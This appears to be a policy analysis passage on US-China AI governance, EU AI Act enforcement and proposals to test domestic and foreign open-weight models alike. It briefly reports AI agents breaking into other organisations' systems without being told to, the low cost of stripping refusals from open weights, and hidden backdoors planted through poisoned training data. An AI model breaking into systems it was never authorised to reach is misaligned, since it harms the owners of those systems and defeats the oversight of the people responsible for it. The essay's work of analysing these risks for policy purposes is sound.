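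Trump made clear the next day that he didn't want to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

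Bessent went slightly further on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the most useful part of the dialogue for dealing with Chinese open-weight models, because Chinese testers could examine a model before anyone can download it, while CAISI normally has to wait for the weights. If the testers used methods that CAISI trusted, a dangerous result might come early enough to act on. But the American benchmark for hacking ability is classified, and the NSA is very unlikely to share it with Beijing, so the exchange would probably have to rely on public methods, such as those in the British and American assessment of K3.

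The Shenzhen meeting doesn't seem to have achieved this. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. That same week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions.

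It is also unclear whether the dialogue met by November, as planned. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain in early December.

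Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could be used, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff. The United States has no federal law that requires such reports, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. In China, Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, has called for mandatory incident reporting and for the two countries to agree on definitions.

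Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without anyone telling it to, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A channel could help in that case, because the developer can check its records and explain that the intrusion was an accident. It would help less with a downloaded model. If a gang in a third country used a copy of K3 to shut down a hospital, Moonshot would have no records of the attack, and Chinese officials might first learn of it from the news.

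### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American directive in June, by contrast, required a licence for foreign use of Anthropic's models.

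The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so K3 and GLM-5.3 should stay available. New open-source exports would get a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's October account of the rules, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry publishes a final list.

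American export rules also exempt published models, but a licence requirement for new open-source releases could let Beijing act before publication. If the final rules require a licence for a model like K3, Chinese officials could delay or block the release of its weights, either because the model is dangerous or because they want to keep it from competitors. In the second case, American companies that had built products on Moonshot's models might be unable to download the next version, however well the current one had done in safety tests.

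## Proposals to hold domestic and foreign models to the same rules

In 2026, people with otherwise very different views wanted American and foreign models to face the same rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, regardless of its country of origin. A commentator who accused Anthropic of trying to eliminate its open-weight competitors proposed the same. Daniel Remler, who wants Washington to weaken Chinese developers, also proposed a single standard for all models. They could agree partly because "the same rules" can mean at least three things.

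### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean **the same test**, where officials give every model the same tasks and score the results the same way. It can mean **the same duty**, where every developer must take the same steps, such as checking its model for hacking ability and training it to refuse dangerous requests. It can also mean **the same remaining risk**, where every model poses about the same danger to the public with its safeguards in place.

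Two models that meet the same legal standard can still pose different risks. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and a law requires each model to refuse 95% of malicious requests. Both models pass, but one developer keeps its model on its own servers and the other publishes the weights. If criminals send 1,000 malicious requests to the closed model, it answers about 50, and the developer can ban the accounts and improve its filters. Criminals who download the open model can remove its refusals. The House chairmen reported that doing this to Z.ai's newest open-weight model costs about $4,400 and leaves a refusal rate of 3% to 6%. At that rate, the model would answer 940 to 970 of the same 1,000 requests, about 19 times as many as the closed model, and its developer wouldn't see any of them.

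The open-weight developer would have to do more than its closed competitor to bring risk down to the same level. It could remove some of the dangerous ability during training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or keep the weights private. It might reasonably call that unequal treatment, but the closed developer could also object to paying for filters that annoy honest customers while a competitor gives away the same ability unfiltered.

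Testers can also choose whether to examine a model as the public gets it or with its safeguards removed. A fair rule would be to test each model in the worst condition that an attacker can realistically put it in. Testers would try to jailbreak a closed model with its filters on, and would strip out an open-weight model's refusals before testing it. The rule would apply regardless of nationality, so OpenAI's gpt-oss would get the same treatment as an open-weight model from Z.ai. But an open-weight model would fail more often than a closed one of equal ability. The proposals mostly leave the choice of test conditions to whoever writes the tests, though it could determine which models pass.

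### Admitting any model that passes

The simplest proposal, in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require every model to pass an assessment of cyber risk, biological weapons risk and loss of human control before entering the American market. Its main principle is that any safety regime adequate for domestic models should also be adequate for Chinese ones. Testing would continue after a model's release, and officials could withdraw the model if they found a flaw that the first tests had missed. The article leaves open who would do the testing, but mentions the proposed industry body modelled on FINRA and private auditors vetted by CAISI.

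MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the duty shouldn't depend on whether a developer publishes its weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake, then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The federal framework's exemption for open weights would then excuse that model from review, even though publishing its weights doesn't make it less likely to break into someone's systems.

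*Regulate, Don't Ban* responds to the objection that foreign developers won't submit their models for review. It argues that China already screens every model before its public can use it, so Beijing could hardly object if the United States also required a review before allowing models onto its market.

The comparison answers Beijing, but China's system is a poor example of equal treatment. It checks mainly for forbidden content, and MacCarthy notes that China has approved no American models. According to Lawfare, the registration system is a gate that works by "eliminating everyone else", and its requirements extend to what goes into building a model. A country that copied this system could exclude every foreign model while claiming to apply the same rules to all.

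American testers don't always need the developer's cooperation, and *Regulate, Don't Ban* cites the government's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 as proof that reviews of Chinese open models are feasible. But requiring a test before Americans may sell a model doesn't stop people from downloading it once its weights are published. If Moonshot publishes weights on Monday and CAISI fails the model on Friday, an American host can still refuse to offer it, but a criminal may have had it for four days. A closed Chinese model is harder to test without cooperation, because testers can reach it only through the developer's service and the developer can change it at any time.

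Another objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that further training or distillation can also remove a closed model's safeguards, and that this is no reason to omit the safeguards.

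Safeguards that some people can remove still help the many users who never try. But the comparison with closed models is weak, because a customer who further trains a closed model usually does so on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the data and refuse the job. Distillation produces a different and often weaker model. The better response to the objection is to test the open model without its refusals, so that it can't pass because of a safeguard that costs $4,400 to remove.

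### The European Union's rules

The European Union already applies one law to domestic and foreign developers. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model reaches the market when it first becomes available there through a programming interface, a cloud service, a download or another product. Publishing weights that people in the EU can download therefore counts as placing a model on the market, even if the developer has no European office and charges nothing.

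The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models with abilities at or near the frontier that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act, but DeepSeek V3, at an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would still fall below it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do, which is useful when developers get more ability out of less computing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports the opposite problem, that tens of models were likely to pass a threshold based on the technology of 2023.

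Open-weight developers are not exempt from these duties. Below the systemic-risk level, they can avoid some paperwork if they release the model under a truly free licence "without monetisation". Kimi K3's licence terms for large hosts would probably disqualify it even if it were less capable.

Europe therefore applies the same duty to open and closed models, but the remaining risk differs. For example, protecting the weights from theft helps only while the developer keeps them private. Once Moonshot publishes K3, anyone can get the weights without stealing them.

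The EU's rules on derivative models are more precise than anything in the American bills. A company that alters a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. About a quarter of the total computing for Cursor's Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor, so Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original, or nine times the EU threshold. Cursor would therefore count as the developer of Composer 2 in Europe, though it would generally have to document only its own changes. A startup that spends a week adjusting Kimi would normally have no developer's duties. But a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether an altered model is dangerous.

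The EU's AI Act also doesn't fully cover companies that host models. It places duties on importers and distributors of AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots, but Freshfields points out that those roles don't apply to general-purpose models. A European company that rents out Kimi K3 therefore doesn't take on Moonshot's duties just by hosting it. The Act also places some duties on businesses that use AI systems, but it exempts people who use them for purely personal purposes.

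### Enforcement against Chinese developers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek's R1 gets a year longer than Kimi K3.

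In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the copyright group alone at more than 30 companies, though that may be the total for both groups.

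It isn't clear how many Chinese companies received the safety questions. The copyright requests went to developers that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, so most of the Chinese companies contacted may have received copyright requests. A summary of training data helps authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, but it gives a hospital little information about whether criminals can use the model to attack it.

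As Arab48 notes, receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission can fine companies for misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, saw the requests as a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach.

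The Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Together they may be able to examine a few models closely, but they probably cannot keep up with every release from the leading Chinese developers.

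The Commission's power over a developer also depends on what the developer could lose in Europe. Moonshot might comply to keep its European customers. DeepSeek could ignore a European fine for R1 as easily as a Californian one, unless it had money or other business in Europe. Foreign developers of systemic-risk models must appoint a representative in the EU, but that mainly gives officials someone to contact. The EU's law covers foreign and open-weight developers without naming China, but there is no evidence yet that a Chinese developer will change a model because of it.

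The European law also can't replace a national-security standard, because it leaves national security to the member states and excludes systems used only for defence.

### Duties on American hosts

In July, MacCarthy proposed a law that would require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to confirm that a foreign open-weight model had a safety certificate before hosting it. A neutral body would write the standards, and authorized auditors would test the models. The duty would fall on companies that American courts can reach, even if a developer such as Moonshot refused to cooperate.

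As worded, this part of MacCarthy's plan treats models unequally because hosts would have to check only foreign ones. An American open-weight model would have to meet the same standards, but a host could offer it without checking. A French model from Mistral would need a certificate even if it were safer than gpt-oss. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring hosts to check every model above a certain level of capability.

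Besides checking a model's certificate, hosts can test the exact version they serve, put filters around it, watch for customers who seem to be planning attacks and withdraw the model if someone finds a serious flaw. A customer using Kimi K3 through an American host would then face much the same controls as a customer using Claude. When customers use models through a host, equal duties could make the remaining risks similar, because the host controls an open-weight model as Anthropic controls its own.

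Few hosts seem to do this now. Remler writes in Just Security that Microsoft is still the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and that Amazon and Google have never made such a claim. Providers may run tests privately, but their customers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

A law would have to distinguish between companies that serve a model and companies that only rent out chips. A company that serves a model knows which one it is running, but a company that rents out chips may see only that a customer has rented a group of machines. Loading Kimi K3 takes at least 20 Nvidia H100 chips, because its files take up 1.56 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. This may help a cloud company notice a large model, but plenty of legitimate work also needs 20 chips.

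According to Froman, Chris McGuire would go further and use export controls to stop anyone, anywhere, from running Chinese models on American AI chips. This would cover hosts in other countries, which the other plans can't reach. But enforcing the rule would require finding out what was running on each chip, and it would irritate allies whose companies use Qwen for harmless work.

A download site such as Hugging Face can recognize and block the official Kimi files, but a file no longer matches exactly if a single number in it is changed. The site would have to look for close matches or require uploaders to declare which model they started with. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American startup improves and someone later hosts in Europe. A certification rule would also have to specify how it applies to such a model. Schnapper-Casteras,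 who is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, would rather punish conduct such as fraud and theft than regulate the models.

MacCarthy accepts that some people would evade the rules, but compares a ban on dangerous models to gun bans, which he says improve public safety even though criminals may still get guns. He argues that a ban would drive the models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies wouldn't go.

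This argument is good for ordinary companies but less convincing for attackers. Somebody has to make and move every illegal gun, whereas one person with a copy of K3 can supply any number of other people. MacCarthy also compares the ban to laws against child sexual abuse images, which are easy to copy too. Those laws are worth having because each image removed reduces some harm. But if a model can attack a power company, one competent criminal who keeps a copy may be enough to carry out an attack.

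### The burden on those who comply

David Sacks and others argue that safety rules slow only the developers who obey them. McGuire makes this argument more carefully. He told Froman that while China is close behind, it will be politically very difficult, and perhaps unwise, for the United States to adopt rules that let China narrow the gap. He would first cut Chinese developers off from American computing, then use the longer lead to write good rules.

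Duties on hosts would partly remove the advantage a foreign developer gets from refusing a test. If no American cloud company may serve an untested model, Moonshot gains nothing in the American market by refusing. It still gains in other countries. A buyer in Indonesia could get K3 at once but would have to wait for an American model to finish its review, so the length of the review matters more than whether it is compulsory.

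Another drawback of McGuire's proposal is that the rules would never take effect if the United States didn't first gain a longer lead, even though American models have already broken into other companies' systems. In *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, Rostoum doubts that restrictions can produce such a lead on their own and thinks the United States has to "out-build" China. Rostoum also argues that a danger serious enough to justify real caution is too serious for either country to handle alone.

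### From published tests to purchasing rules

Remler's plan has three steps and could begin without a new law. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST would then work with American developers to turn the tests into standards, aimed mainly at cloud companies, coding tools and business software. Finally, officials would use the evidence to restrict models that fail, probably under the ICTS rules.

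He thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He also thinks labelling services that use Chinese models, as some officials have suggested, would be meaningless without test results. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

In *Red Lines*, Remler also proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. CAISI and its British counterpart took a week to assess Kimi K3 and covered only hacking, so a three-day report would have to be a rough warning, with fuller results later. Even a rough warning would help, because hosts start serving a popular model on the day its weights are released.

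Remler says that any model that met his standards would count as safe, whatever its origin, but that on the evidence so far no Chinese model would come close. His claim about Chinese models is too broad where hijacking is concerned, since public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. His standards also aren't neutral in practice, because they would count ideological alignment with a foreign adversary against a model. A model could fail for repeating Beijing's view of Taiwan, but not for repeating Washington's view on any subject.

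The last step is also unequal, because the ICTS rules apply only to technology linked to a foreign adversary. Officials could use them to ban K3, but not gpt-oss or a Mistral model with the same failing score. Congress would have to pass a new law to make the consequences equal.

Purchasing rules come closer to treating domestic and foreign models equally. An agency could require in its contracts that any AI agent handling official email resist a set of hijacking attacks, whoever built the underlying model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 would probably fail, as might an American model from a careless developer, while GLM-5.2 might pass. The current order against DeepSeek names the supplier, so it would apply even if the company's next model did well on such a test.

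This could take years. NIST published Special Publication 800-171, the precedent Remler cites, in 2015, and the Pentagon gave contractors until the end of 2017 to follow it. With a capability lag of around six months, several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time. The contract could instead refer to the latest version of a test, so officials wouldn't need to rewrite the rule for each new attack.

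Under purchasing standards, officials would also have to decide what to do when a Chinese model passes. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of all federal systems, so a good score on a hijacking test presumably wouldn't change their minds. If officials would exclude the model anyway, they should say that they object to its origin and not make the developer test it.

### Risks that depend on origin

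McGuire makes a serious case for treating a model's origin as a risk in itself. The United States already bans Chinese cars and routers on security grounds, and he argues that a Chinese model that writes software for cars and routers is no safer. Testing can't rule out the hidden flaws he worries about, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts.

If a model inserts a security flaw into the code it writes on one request in a million, at random, testers who try 10,000 requests have only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A deliberate backdoor could be even harder to find, because it might respond only to a phrase that no tester would think of.

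An American model could also contain a backdoor, planted by a dishonest employee or by an outsider who slipped poisoned text into the training data. Officials see a difference in how likely each government is to order one. Remler notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work, and argues that no Chinese company can really refuse. An American company can at least challenge an order in court, as Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech did in June.

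How much this law matters depends on whether the developer runs the model or users download it. Chinese officials could order a change to the model behind DeepSeek's own app at any time, and earlier tests would not reveal it. They can't alter a copy that a hospital has already downloaded, so any sabotage would have to be in the weights from the start, and outsiders could study those weights for years. There is a good case for rules based on a model's country of origin for services that send data to China, and for uses such as power-station software, where one hidden flaw could be disastrous. The case is much weaker for an Airbnb assistant that answers questions about check-in times.

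Other countries can apply the same reasoning to the United States. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. In June, an order from Washington cut off Europeans' access to two of those models. A rule against models from countries whose governments can interfere with them would be neutral in form, but American companies might object if other countries adopted it.

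### Hidden protectionism and shared testing

*Regulate, Don't Ban* describes the claim that only Chinese open models are too risky as a "smokescreen for protectionism". A rule that never mentions China can also protect American companies. Officials could require developers to hand unreleased models to the NSA, or to pay for audits that only a very large company can afford. OpenAI could meet both requirements far more easily than Mistral could.

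Allies are already wary of being discriminated against. After the June directive against Anthropic's models, the European Commission said that measures to deal with the risks of advanced AI "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission was making a political appeal about access to American models, but a French developer shut out of the American market could make the same complaint.

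Publishing the tests would make hidden protectionism easier to detect. If every American model passes a test and every foreign one fails, outsiders can check whether the test measures danger or only familiarity with American procedures. They can't do this with the benchmark in the current federal review because it is classified.

Sharing the work with other governments would help too. Remler suggests that the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which already share testing methods, should start making regular joint assessments. He would also bring in partners such as India, the Netherlands and Taiwan. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues instead for a neutral international agency whose findings all governments would accept, and for inviting China to help build it.

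The choice between them is mostly about whether China takes part. Remler's group could start sooner and share more sensitive methods, but Beijing would probably dismiss its findings. An agency with Chinese members might get access to a model like K3 before publication, when finding a problem can still prevent harm. But no government will want to show a rival its best tests for hacking or biological weapons. The members could begin with public tests and run their own secret ones at home, though a model could then pass the agency's tests and still fail the secret US ones.

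MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more bargaining power with China if it made safety tests a condition of access to the American market for everyone. Exempting open-weight models would give up market access as an incentive. His argument is plausible for a company like Moonshot that charges American hosts, but less so for one that earns nothing from them.

### How the proposals compare

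The table shows how far each proposal would reach along the four routes by which a model gets to American users.

| Proposal | Developer's own service | Private download | American host | American product built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test as a condition of market access | Yes, if officials can block a service that skips the test | Official download sites only | Yes | Yes, if altered models need a new test |
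| EU-style duties on developers | Yes, if the developer values the market | The developer's duties before publication; nothing after | No duty from hosting alone | Only a maker that adds more than a third of the original computing |
| Certificates checked by hosts | No | American download sites only | Yes | Through the host |
| Remler's standards, then restrictions | At the last step | Warnings to users | Yes | Yes |
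| Purchasing standard | Federal work | Federal work | Federal work | Federal work |
| McGuire's ban by origin | Yes | Businesses, but not individuals | Yes | Yes, if the law defines a Chinese derivative |
| International testing body | If governments act on its findings | Only if it tests before publication | If governments act on its findings | If it also tests altered models |

The next table shows how the same proposals would apply to four models, according to the proposals' supporters. Claude Fable 5 is American and closed, and gpt-oss is American and open-weight. The others are an open-weight model from Mistral, in France, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

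| Proposal | Claude Fable 5 | gpt-oss | Mistral model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test as a condition of market access | Must pass; Anthropic can repair it later | Must pass; nobody can repair copies | Same as gpt-oss | Same, but testers may have to wait for the weights |
| EU-style duties on developers | Full duties if it has systemic risk | Same | Same | Same, but fines are harder to collect |
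| Certificates checked by hosts | No check | No check | Check | Check |
| Remler's standards, then restrictions | Failure may cost it customers | Same | Same | Failure may lead to a ban |
| Purchasing standard | Must pass for federal work | Same | Same | Same, unless an origin ban also applies |
| McGuire's ban by origin | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Banned, whatever its test results |
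| International testing body | Same test | Same test | Same test | Same test, if China takes part |

How a rule treats Mistral helps show whether the rule is really about security. Mistral is based in France, an American ally, so a rule that treats its models worse than equally capable American ones needs a reason other than Chinese law. Only the host certificates, as MacCarthy words them, clearly treat Mistral's models worse.

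The biggest gap in all the proposals is private downloads. Suppose a criminal in Chicago downloaded Kimi K3 on 27 July and keeps it on rented machines abroad. A failed test in August wouldn't remove that copy, and neither would a certificate rule, a purchasing standard or McGuire's ban. If American sites stopped carrying later versions, the criminal could probably find them on a site in another country.

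Applying the same rule to domestic and foreign models can affect downloads only before the developer publishes the weights. The rule could require every developer to test its model with the refusals removed, and to withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. OpenAI and Mistral would probably comply, since both have a lot to lose in the United States. Moonshot would comply if it valued its American licence fees enough, or if the Chinese government told it to.
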